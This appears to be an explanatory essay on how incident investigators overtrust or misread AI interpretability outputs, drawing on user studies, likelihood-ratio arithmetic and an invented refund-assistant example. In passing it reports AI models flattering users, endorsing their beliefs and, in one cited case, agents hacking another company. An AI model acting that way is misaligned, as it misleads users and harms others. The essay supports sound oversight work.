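# Overtrust and confirmation bias when investigators read interpretability outputs

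## What interpretability outputs show and how readers misjudge them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a model arrives at its results. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a modern AI model follows. Developers set up a training process that adjusts the model's internal numbers until they fit the training data, and even the developers cannot read those numbers the way they would read a program. Interpretability tools turn some of this inner working into something a person can look at, such as a bar chart of the inputs that counted most, colours laid over a photograph or a paragraph, a list of active internal features, or a written explanation. All of these are called interpretability outputs.

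Investigators use interpretability tools when a deployed system has misbehaved and someone has to explain why. The outputs can help a good deal, but they can also mislead, because the reader has to judge whether an output describes the model correctly and whether it is relevant to the failure. People get both judgments wrong in fairly consistent ways.

### Incident reviews

In an incident review, investigators establish what went wrong and why, usually so that the organisation can prevent a repeat. Airlines, hospitals and industrial plants have long done such reviews. For AI, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the definition of an incident used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. That definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical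 infrastructure, breaches of rights or legal duties, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Reviews of serious incidents can be long. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem and two outside research firms published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

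Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are design and development choices, such as the training data or the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with false content. Cognitive errors are failures in how the AI system handles the task, such as misunderstanding a user's request. Investigators can use these categories to form hypotheses. To test them, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools.

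An investigator can gather further evidence by rerunning the failed conversation with an interpretability tool attached to the model to see what was going on inside it. Logs record what the system did, but an interpretability output seems to show why, which makes it very attractive to someone who has to explain the failure in a report.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

The following incident is invented, and it will serve as the running example. A retailer uses a refund assistant, a language model that chats with customers, looks up the refund policy and approves or refuses each request. It has approved 40 refunds that the policy forbids. The review has three candidate causes:

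- the assistant gives way to upset customers;
- it retrieved an outdated policy document;
- it followed a system prompt that someone had changed.

The team lead suspects that the assistant gives in to upset customers. She runs an interpretability tool on the conversations, and it shows an active feature labelled "calming an upset person".

All three causes are plausible. Ezell and colleagues recount that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable; even with full access to its own model, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each beneficial alone, had combined badly. They also describe how xAI's Grok chatbot brought up a political topic in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt in May 2025. Their list of causes includes unclear or poor-quality information. The team lead's suspicion is plausible too. In *Emotion Concepts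 and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence, among other things, how often the model flatters and agrees when it should not.

### What appears on the screen

An attribution chart gives each part of the input a score, usually drawn as a bar pointing left or right. In the refund case, the word "furious" might have a long bar towards "approve" and the purchase date a short one towards "refuse". SHAP, one of the most widely used tools, bases its scores on a result in game theory about how to divide credit for a joint outcome fairly among players, with the input features as the players. A heat map shows the same sort of information as colour over the words of a message or the pixels of an image.

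Some attribution methods score pieces of the input by removing or altering them and measuring the effect on the output. Others use the gradient, which is how steeply the output would change if a given input changed by a tiny amount. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that many gradient methods give only a straight-line approximation of the true effect, and that it is sometimes poor. They also cite tests from 2018 in which some gradient methods produced attributions that did not depend on the model at all, which a person could not tell from looking at one such attribution map.

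Sparse autoencoder features take more explaining. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Single positions in that list (neurons) tend to respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one gets nowhere much. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few parts:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

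Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed direction (a feature), each z is how strongly that feature is currently active, and b is a constant. Training rewards the second network for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for using many non-zero z's. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such networks on one small language model, each with 73,728 features and 80 to 320 of them active at a time.

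Investigators see one page per feature. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) displays snippets of text on which the feature was active, a box for typing a sentence to see if the feature responds, a grid of the model's right and wrong classifications on those texts, and a plot of the feature's strength against the model's predicted probabilities. Most tools add a short label, commonly written by another language model based on the snippets. Investigators may also see a ranked list of features, and the ranking rule matters a lot. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) had earlier started from the features whose activity differed most between a well-behaved model and a misbehaving one. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, they warn that those features need not cause the misbehaviour,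 and instead rank features by an estimate of how much each one raised the probability of the bad reply.

A feature list is also incomplete. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew every true feature, then tested whether sparse autoencoders would find them. In the more realistic version, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while still accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. The features they recovered were almost entirely the most frequent ones. If the same holds for real models, whatever made the refund assistant misbehave could well be missing from the list.

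Written explanations are the easiest outputs to read. A model can write one about itself when a user asks it to justify an answer, and newer tools generate text directly from the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one network to describe a set of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from those words alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions.

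The method has helped diagnose real problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The written explanations suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a foreign speaker, which led the team to look for and find training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. But the explanations can also contain false details. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about details, and they use the explanations to form hypotheses that they then check by other methods.

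### Faithful and plausible

An output is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. The usual definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which gives the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will believe it and act on reasoning that the model never used. The paper suggests this may be the worst case. An implausible explanation at least puts people on their guard.

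*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as agreement with the user's own understanding of the model, so it varies with that user's knowledge and biases. The label "calming an upset person" is highly plausible to a team lead who already blames the assistant's soft manner, but a colleague who maintains the policy documents may be unconvinced.

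Language models are particularly good at giving plausible explanations of themselves. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models pushes their explanations towards what sounds convincing, at the expense of accuracy. Faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, remains hard to measure because nobody can observe that reasoning directly. Researchers use stand-in tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

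An explanation can predict the model's behaviour and still be wrong about how the model produces it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too. Suppose every customer who received a forbidden refund was angry and had also asked about a product that only the outdated document covers. "It approves when the customer is angry" would then fit all 40 cases but could still be wrong about how the assistant reached its decisions. Sharkey and colleagues advise treating any description of a model's parts as a hypothesis until it has been tested, and they complain that interpretability researchers often skip this step.

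### Overtrust, overreliance, confirmation bias and anchoring

Overtrust is believing a tool or its output more than its accuracy warrants. The team lead overtrusts the tool if she treats the label as an established fact about the assistant, when it is a short guess at what some snippets have in common. Some trust is reasonable, and a tool that is right nine times in ten deserves a good deal of it. Professionals also overtrust these tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that data scientists "over-trust and misuse" them.

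Overreliance is acting on an output when it is wrong. If the outdated document caused the bad refunds, but the team lead rewrites the assistant's instructions on tone and closes the case, she has overrelied on the tool. The document will keep causing bad refunds. Belief and action often go together, but either can occur without the other. She might believe the label completely but do no damage because a colleague insists on checking the documents first. Or she might doubt the label but copy it into the "cause" box anyway because the report is due at five.

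Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or remembering evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. The team lead shows this bias when she scrolls past the active feature labelled "dates and deadlines", which might have sent her to the policy documents, and stops at the one about calming people. She could do this even if she thought the tool fairly unreliable, so confirmation bias does not require overtrust.

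Investigators who pick features by how well their labels fit may overlook the one with the largest effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, a problem similar to the refund assistant's suspected fault. The top feature in their ranking responded most strongly to heated political argument, so they named it "provocative". Artificially strengthening it increased undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than strengthening any other feature they tested. An investigator looking for a label like "flattery" or "reassurance" would presumably have overlooked it.

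Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer or label seen, and it needs no prior belief. Suppose a reviewer with no theory about the case first reads the label "calming an upset person". Every snippet below it then looks to her like somebody being soothed. Had she read the snippets first, she might have noticed that most concern late parcels and written "delivery complaints". In confirmation bias, the reader already holds a belief before opening the tool. The two can produce the same wrong finding, and reviewers may be unable to tell which one caused it.

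Hindsight bias makes an event seem more foreseeable than it was. It becomes a problem when a review turns from the event's causes to the people involved.

### How far an output should move a belief

The natural question to put to an output is how well it fits the suspected cause, and by that standard the feature label is excellent news for the team lead's theory. The question people tend to leave out is how well it would fit if the theory were false. The likelihood ratio combines the two:

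likelihood ratio = P(output | suspected cause is real) ÷ P(output | suspected cause is not real)

P(A | B) is the probability of A supposing that B is true. The ratio feeds into a rule for changing one's mind, which is Bayes' theorem in a convenient form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false, so a 50% probability is odds of 1 to 1 and a 90% probability is odds of 9 to 1. Prior odds are the odds an investigator assigns before seeing the output, and posterior odds are the odds they assign afterward.

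Say the team lead gives her own theory 50%, the outdated document 30% and the changed prompt 20%. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) She assumes that the tool would show the calming feature 90% of the time if the assistant really gives way to upset customers, and 10% of the time otherwise. The ratio is 9, and her belief jumps from 50% to 90%. But where did the 10% come from? People who want a refund that the rules forbid are often upset, and a polite assistant will try to calm them whether or not it then hands over the money. The "otherwise" figure is an average over the rival causes, weighted by how likely each is:

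P(output | not her theory) = (0.3 × P(output | old document) + 0.2 × P(output | changed prompt)) ÷ 0.5

If the feature would also be active 90% of the time under both of those, the average is 90%, the ratio is 1, and her belief should stay at 50%.

Some evidence suggests that the higher figure is closer to the truth. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 twelve messages from imaginary users, ranging from a baby's first steps to a break-in in progress, and measured emotion-related directions in its activations just before it replied. All twelve activated the direction for "loving", which they read as consistent with a general tendency to respond with empathy. They derived these directions by averaging the model's activity over stories about each emotion, so they are not sparse autoencoder features. Still, a warmth signal that appears with every customer can't be used to identify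 those who got a forbidden refund.

A retrieval log can be much stronger evidence than the interpretability output, even though it has no label and nothing resembling an explanation. Suppose the log shows that the assistant opened the outdated document in all 40 conversations. This is nearly certain if the document is to blame and has, say, a one in ten chance otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Prior odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7, and the belief that the document is to blame rises from 30% to about 81%.

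An output should not change readers' beliefs if they would find it equally convincing whether or not the suspected cause is real. A statistical test might detect a subtle difference between the outputs in the two cases, but if a reader cannot see that difference, the fact that she is convinced is not evidence that the cause is real.

Interpretability outputs can look equally good whether or not they reflect something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with randomized weights. They then scored how well written explanations of the features predicted where those features were active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar, although the random copies had learned nothing. The features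 themselves did differ. Those from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular words, and did not grow more abstract in later layers as the real model's did. Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model intact and froze parts of the sparse autoencoder at random values. The interpretability score was 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. These scores are not probabilities and do not convert directly into a likelihood ratio, but a good score on its own is clearly weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

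Searching through a long list weakens the evidence further. Suppose the tool displays 50 active features and, if the team lead's theory is false, each has an independent 3% chance of having a label that seems to fit it. The probability that at least one label fits is then 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Even if a fitting label always appeared when the theory was true, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.28, which would raise her confidence in the theory from 50% to 56%.

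## Checking that investigators can read the tool

An investigator can weigh an output against other possible causes only if she knows what the output shows. A team lead who mistakes the longest bar on a chart for the assistant's decision starts from a wrong fact, and careful reasoning afterwards won't correct it. So the first check comes before any incident, and tests whether the people who will use the tool can read it. Most of the research on this question tested data scientists and others who build models, and many of them could not read the outputs correctly.

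### Six planted problems

The finding that data scientists overtrust interpretability tools comes from two linked studies. Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their everyday work, then built those problems into a dataset. The data came from the 1994 US census, and a model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. To imitate a common way of filling in missing values, the researchers replaced the age with 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners. The model learned to associate being 38 with high income, and a chart of age against income had a spike at 38.

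Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then received the data, the model, a printed tutorial and one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and the other six used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up one curve per input feature, so a person can look at each curve directly. The researchers marked generously, counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as finding the problem.

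Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, which slightly overstates what they noticed on their own because the questions practically raised two of the problems. On those two, ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight realised that they could not improve the model by looking at explanations of 20 wrong predictions. The other four problems were errors in the data that participants had to notice unprompted, and they did so 11 times out of a possible 44. Four people noticed the spike at 38, three noticed that two columns held the same information about education, three noticed the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one noticed that the data had three different names for federal employees.

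Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One participant noticed the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test was bound to agree, because the false ages were in the data and both methods picked them up. Investigators learn very little by checking a chart against the same faulty records used to make it.

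Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two others mostly gave up on theirs, one after failing to work out how SHAP calculates its scores. With 11 participants, these counts are imprecise, so the researchers followed up with a survey.

### Rearranged names and the score axis

The survey had 197 respondents with machine learning experience and used the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts. For the other half, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names on the charts of overall importance and of single predictions, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa.

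The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence that the underlying model was reasonable. They made no significant difference to confidence that the explanations were reasonable, to how often people voiced a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, or to how ready people thought the model was for deployment. A survey of this size could have missed small differences in these measures. Across the whole survey, 18.3% rated the model's readiness low, 14.2% were neutral, and about two thirds were in favour. The chart was the faulty part, but it made people doubt the model. That mistake would be awkward in an incident review, where everybody already expects the model to be at fault.

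The survey also asked what the axes of each chart represented. One axis always showed a score and was titled "Score" or "Shap value".

| Type of chart | Accurate description of the score axis | Partly accurate | Only repeated the title | Did not understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature across its range of values | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
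| The whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

Everyone had access to a tutorial. Those who misunderstood the axis often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers recorded in the data.

For SHAP, the score has an exact meaning. For any single output,

model's score = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The average score is the model's average output over a reference set of cases, and each φ is the amount one input feature adds to or subtracts from that average. For yes-or-no decisions, the charts commonly use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means yes and no are equally likely, and a negative value means no is more likely.

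Suppose the refund assistant's average score for "approve" is −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. In one conversation, the word "furious" contributes +1.5, the order value +0.9 and the purchase date −0.8, bringing the score to −0.4, or about 40%. The longest bar on the chart points towards "approve", but the assistant will probably refuse, so a reader who takes the bars for predictions would wrongly expect approval. Deleting "furious" also wouldn't necessarily lower the score by exactly 1.5, because SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

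### What experience buys

The survey measured how accurately people read the charts by asking questions with a known answer, such as "which is the third most important feature?" Accuracy rose with years of machine learning experience and with how much machine learning people did in their daily work. People with more experience and people who read the charts more accurately also gave the model lower ratings for deployment.

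The effect was not large, however. Kaur and colleagues describe experience and confidence in the explanations as strongly negatively correlated, but the correlation was −0.17, and for confidence in the model it was −0.27. Experience therefore accounts for roughly 3% and 7% of the variation. The researchers had not preregistered these analyses. Some experienced people still rationalised what they saw. One respondent with four years of machine learning experience looked at the rearranged charts and reported no "red flags", while another with two months' experience worried about the bump in the late thirties and gave a sensible reason why the model would not hold up. The researchers attribute this difference to the newcomer's understanding of the tool. Without that understanding, experience sometimes made people more willing to trust their intuition.

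A later experiment suggests that understanding the tool is not enough either. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners the same kind of income data and five multiple-choice questions. Twenty-five had no interpretability tool and wrote their own code, with some hints. The others had SHAP charts, GAM charts or one of two interactive dashboards, from Microsoft and Google.

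People without a tool took 19.7 minutes on average and got 59% right. The four groups with tools took 3 to 5 minutes and got 41 to 44% right, which is barely better than guessing. Guessing would average 40% because two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

The researchers explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People can get such an answer from a chart at a glance. Someone who has to write code for the chart spends longer with the data and is more likely to read the documentation. The researchers had hoped the dashboards would make people think harder, but they required more mental effort than the static charts without improving accuracy.

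The exact size of the gap may not be reliable. Times in the group without tools varied widely (the standard deviation was 17 minutes), and the researchers deliberately wrote wrong options that would tempt someone who only glanced at the chart, though real reviews contain tempting wrong answers too.

Neither experience nor a correct understanding of what the tool could do predicted whether people settled for a good-enough answer. Both were weakly associated with choosing the visually obvious wrong option less often (the correlation for correct understanding was −0.27). Confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy. In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (−0.25), whereas in the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (0.49). The tasks differed, however. The survey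 asked people to read a fact off a chart, while the experiment mostly asked them to draw a conclusion from it, as an incident review does. People may know roughly whether they can read a chart but have much less idea whether they can draw the right conclusion from it, though neither study was designed to compare the two.

### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

Participants in the census studies could use everyday knowledge to reason about the income data. An investigator has the harder job of finding out what is wrong with a system when the tool's output may not contain the answer. Three other studies are relevant to this job.

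*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 54 people acted as quality assurance testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some of the models had known faults. One relied on the background, another had been trained on wrongly labelled images, and a third had lost the trained values in its top layer.

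Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or a scrambled top layer because the predictions were visibly wrong, and they rarely mentioned the heat maps. The background model's heat maps did contain evidence that it relied on the background. In a separate computer test on birds and dogs, 15 attribution methods all put weight on the background when the model relied on it, and most participants who saw the background model's maps noted that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Their median ratings for the three kinds of heat map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Two of the three kinds of map therefore made people more doubtful, but some still recommended the model.

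An incident review starts from a visibly wrong result, such as 40 forbidden refunds, so a reviewer can easily credit the heat map with revealing a fault that the refunds had already revealed. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the dog breeds in their study are familiar, and that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they know nothing about.

The obvious follow-up is whether people do better when someone tells them what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. A spurious signal is something that happens to go with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on such signals and left the other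 group in the dark. Participants again rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5, and these were the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

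Without a warning, no group conclusively rejected the flawed model. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores did. A concept score measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user chose in advance, such as "stripes", so somebody must already have thought of the right concept. The warning also made two of the four groups less willing to recommend the sound model.

A related computer test by Adebayo and colleagues shows how a heat map can mislead even a competent reader. When they added a tag to an X-ray and showed it to a model that did not rely on tags, the heat maps still tended to highlight the tag. A reader who suspected that the model relied on the tag would have taken this as confirmation. The tools also worked poorly on a blurred background, which has no obvious object to highlight, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

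*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) is the most encouraging study. Eighteen machine learning practitioners each spent an hour with a model that classified ten species of birds, and two thirds of them identified bugs. They found 3.5 on average, with workable fixes, and the best found seven. The planted bugs were the kind people missed in the dog-breed studies. For instance, the model recognised gila woodpeckers by the cactus in the picture.

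Several features of the study probably helped participants. They had many kinds of output to compare, including text summaries of which visual features went with which species, and a page listing what a bird expert would look for. They knew they had taken over an intern's model and had to find its problems. They explained their thinking aloud to a researcher, who later took them through four specific failures. Participants considered cases where the model gave the right answer for a wrong reason only when nudged. There was no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of their success came from the explanations and how much from an hour of guided attention. Balayn and colleagues also report that some participants misread the explanations and identified the wrong bugs because of confirmation bias.

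Practitioners new to computer vision found fewer bugs, and those who found at most one did not know where to start. Three of the most experienced practitioners also found at most one, because they did not think looking at the model's features was the way to find bugs.

### Professional auditors

None of these five studies reports results for people who audit or investigate AI systems for a living, so applying the findings to them is extrapolation. The closest is the 2020 dog-breed study, in which Adebayo and colleagues recruited people through a university mailing list and asked them to imagine that they were quality assurance testers.

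The extrapolation could go wrong in either direction. Auditors are used to asking for evidence and might be less impressed by a polished chart. They may also have less machine learning practice than data scientists, and in the 2020 survey such practice predicted accurate reading. The task also differs, since most of these participants rated a model's readiness or answered questions about data, whereas an incident investigator begins with a known failure in a deployed system. Balayn and colleagues studied only models still in development and left bugs found after deployment for later work.

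All five studies also used tables or photographs. None tested whether people can read the outputs the refund team would see, which are pages of sparse autoencoder features and written accounts of a language model's activations.

### A short reading test

An organisation can check whether its investigators can read a tool by giving them a short test with known answers before they interpret that tool in a review. It should not assume they can read it because they are experts, have used it before or have attended the training.

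The person setting the test needs a system with faults they planted themselves, so that they know the right answers. For the refund team, this could be a copy of the assistant trained to approve any request that mentions a gift card. The setter should confirm that the fault took hold, for example with the spurious score from Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper. The setter adds the words "gift card" to requests that the copy refuses, and the score is the share it now approves. The researchers treated a model as relying on a signal if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal they tested. The test also needs a sound copy, or investigators will learn to expect a fault every time.

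The test could then ask an investigator to do the following, without help from colleagues:

1. Explain what the score on each chart means, in her own words and without reusing the axis title. For a feature page, explain what the strength of a feature measures and where its label came from.
2. Work out from a chart what the system did. The invented chart with "furious" on it would do nicely, because the longest bar suggests the wrong answer.
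3. Pick out what the tool can and cannot do from a mixed list. In the 2020 survey some people expected the charts to check automatically for social bias in the data, which no tool could do.
4. Look at outputs from the faulty copy and the sound copy, without knowing which is which, and write down anything suspicious. She should get no hint about gift cards.
5. Answer at least one question that the output cannot settle, where the right response is to say so.
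6. Rate her confidence in each answer from 1 to 7.

The confidence ratings don't count towards the mark. The investigator and the person who set the test compare them with the results, since someone who scores badly with a confidence of 6 needs to know it more than someone who scores badly with a confidence of 2. In any multiple-choice question, one wrong option should be the answer that a quick look at the chart suggests, as in the 2024 experiment. The test should not tell people that a chart might be scrambled. Whether they would accept a placebo explanation should be measured separately.

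A short test measures ability only roughly. Suppose it has ten questions of equal difficulty, each with four options and one right answer, and the pass mark is eight. Someone guessing blindly has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of passing. Someone who would get 90% of such questions right in the long run passes 93% of the time, but someone who would get only 60% right still passes about 17% of the time. More questions would separate these two better, but the test would take longer.

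An investigator who fails the test can still interview staff, read logs and check the policy documents, but she should not write down what the interpretability output means. She can retake the test after practice, with a different planted fault. Everybody should retake it when the tool changes, and passing on one tool should not count for another. In the 2020 survey, people given GAM charts read them more accurately than people given SHAP charts for the same data.

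### What a pass does not guarantee

None of these researchers tried using a reading test to decide who may interpret a tool, so there is no direct evidence that one improves incident reviews. The supporting evidence is a modest correlation between accurate reading and caution in the 2020 survey, and careful people may simply do better at both. The better argument for a test is that the alternative, handing out a tutorial, left about half of the survey's respondents unable to say what the main axis meant.

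Passing the test shows that an investigator can read the tool when she tries, but not that she will make the effort under deadline pressure. In the 2024 experiment, people with a correct idea of the tool were about as likely as anyone else to settle for a good-enough answer. The test is also unusual in that she knows it contains traps.

Passing the gift-card exercise also doesn't protect an investigator from confirmation bias. The exercise tests whether she can find an unsuspected fault in a system she has no opinion about. In a real review she will usually have an opinion, and her manager may have a stronger one.

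An investigator can only read what the tool shows. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model with 10% of its labels flipped and compared its heat maps for the mislabelled images with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried, on a scale where 1 means identical. Even a perfect reader would have struggled to tell from such a map that the label was wrong. If the refund assistant's fault changes the tool's output as little, an investigator with full marks will miss it too and will need another way to find it.

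## Measuring how often readers accept random or wrong explanations

A reading test shows whether an investigator can work out what a chart displays, but not how she would react to a chart that contains no information. A placebo explanation can test this. It is text or a chart that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the case, such as a heat map with randomly scattered colours or a paragraph written about a different conversation. If placebos convince her about as often as real outputs do, her conviction is very weak evidence that an explanation is right, however well she reads charts. Kaur and colleagues came close to such a test by rearranging charts, and people stayed about as confident in the explanations as before.

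### Placebo explanations

Psychologists studied placebo explanations, which contain no information, in interactions between people before anyone tested them on users of AI. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz reported in 1978 that such explanations could sway people, but that they stopped working when the stakes were raised, while informative explanations still worked. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) suggests that inattention may explain this.

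Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in 2019 with a system that recommended healthy choices. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that real and placebo explanations changed people's reported trust by the same amount. Other placebo studies it reviews had mixed results. In one, placebo explanations strongly raised agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. In another, they raised trust only if people thought a human had written them. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that in content moderation, placebo explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators.

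Lai and Tan found in 2019 that nonsensical explanations could make people more willing to accept a model's predictions. But Papenmeier and colleagues found that such explanations could damage trust when people were identifying offensive texts.

In work on chess puzzles, Shymanski and colleagues found that people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebos. But users rated the two kinds as equally satisfying, as Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Without Usefulness*. So asking investigators whether they found an output helpful is a poor way to tell whether it was a placebo.

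### Real explanations of wrong predictions

In a review, investigators will rarely see a pure placebo and are much more likely to see a genuine output attached to a wrong answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied that situation with 950 people recruited online, 50 for each of 19 small studies. It tested four ways of explaining image classifiers. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photo to patches of training photos.

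In the task most relevant here, each person saw a photo and a prediction with its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the bird species and objects so people would have to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge. The last column below is the first percentage divided by the second, or the likelihood ratio for a reader's "yes".

| Explanation and photos | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Likelihood ratio |
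|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| GradCAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every row. If someone thought a prediction had a 50% chance of being right, learning that one of these readers found it convincing should raise that to 58% in the best row (ProtoPNet) and 51% in the worst.

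Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which is misleading. They did not ask participants what they believed beforehand, and non-experts looking at unnamed birds had little basis for a prior belief. Being persuaded by a poor explanation without a prior belief is overtrust. The study also had no group without explanations, because with the bird names hidden, that group would have had no way to judge the predictions. It therefore shows that people accept wrong predictions that come with explanations, but not how much the explanations increased acceptance.

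Comparing explanations side by side sometimes helped. In a second task, people saw four predictions for the same photo, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25%. On photos the model classified correctly, people with GradCAM maps got 71.2% right, and those with the other three methods got between 33.8% and 54.5%. On photos the model misclassified, people got 26.4% right with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The results on misclassified photos are discouraging for incident reviews, which start from cases the system got wrong.

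Participants still valued the explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk uses.

### Clinicians

Paid online volunteers may have little interest in birds. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) instead tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays with an AI system's suggested finding, such as pneumonia. The researchers set the system to be right 70% of the time. For 20 of the X-rays participants saw only the suggestion, and for the rest they also saw a heat map, a written explanation or both. To motivate participants, the study paid the best-performing fifth double.

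Written explanations led to significant overreliance. Adding a heat map to the text reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the four arrangements.

Three radiologists had also rated how clinically accurate each explanation was, from 1 to 7. This rating measures whether the statements about the X-ray were true, not whether they matched the model's computation. When the AI was wrong, a poorly rated explanation tended to help, because clinicians noticed that something was off, while a highly rated one made things worse. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants agreed more readily when they saw its explanation, which contained a lot of accurate information, than when they didn't. So checking that the statements in an explanation are true doesn't protect against a wrong conclusion. In the refund case, a written explanation might accurately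 report that the customer was angry and that the assistant apologised and approved the refund, even though the outdated document was the cause.

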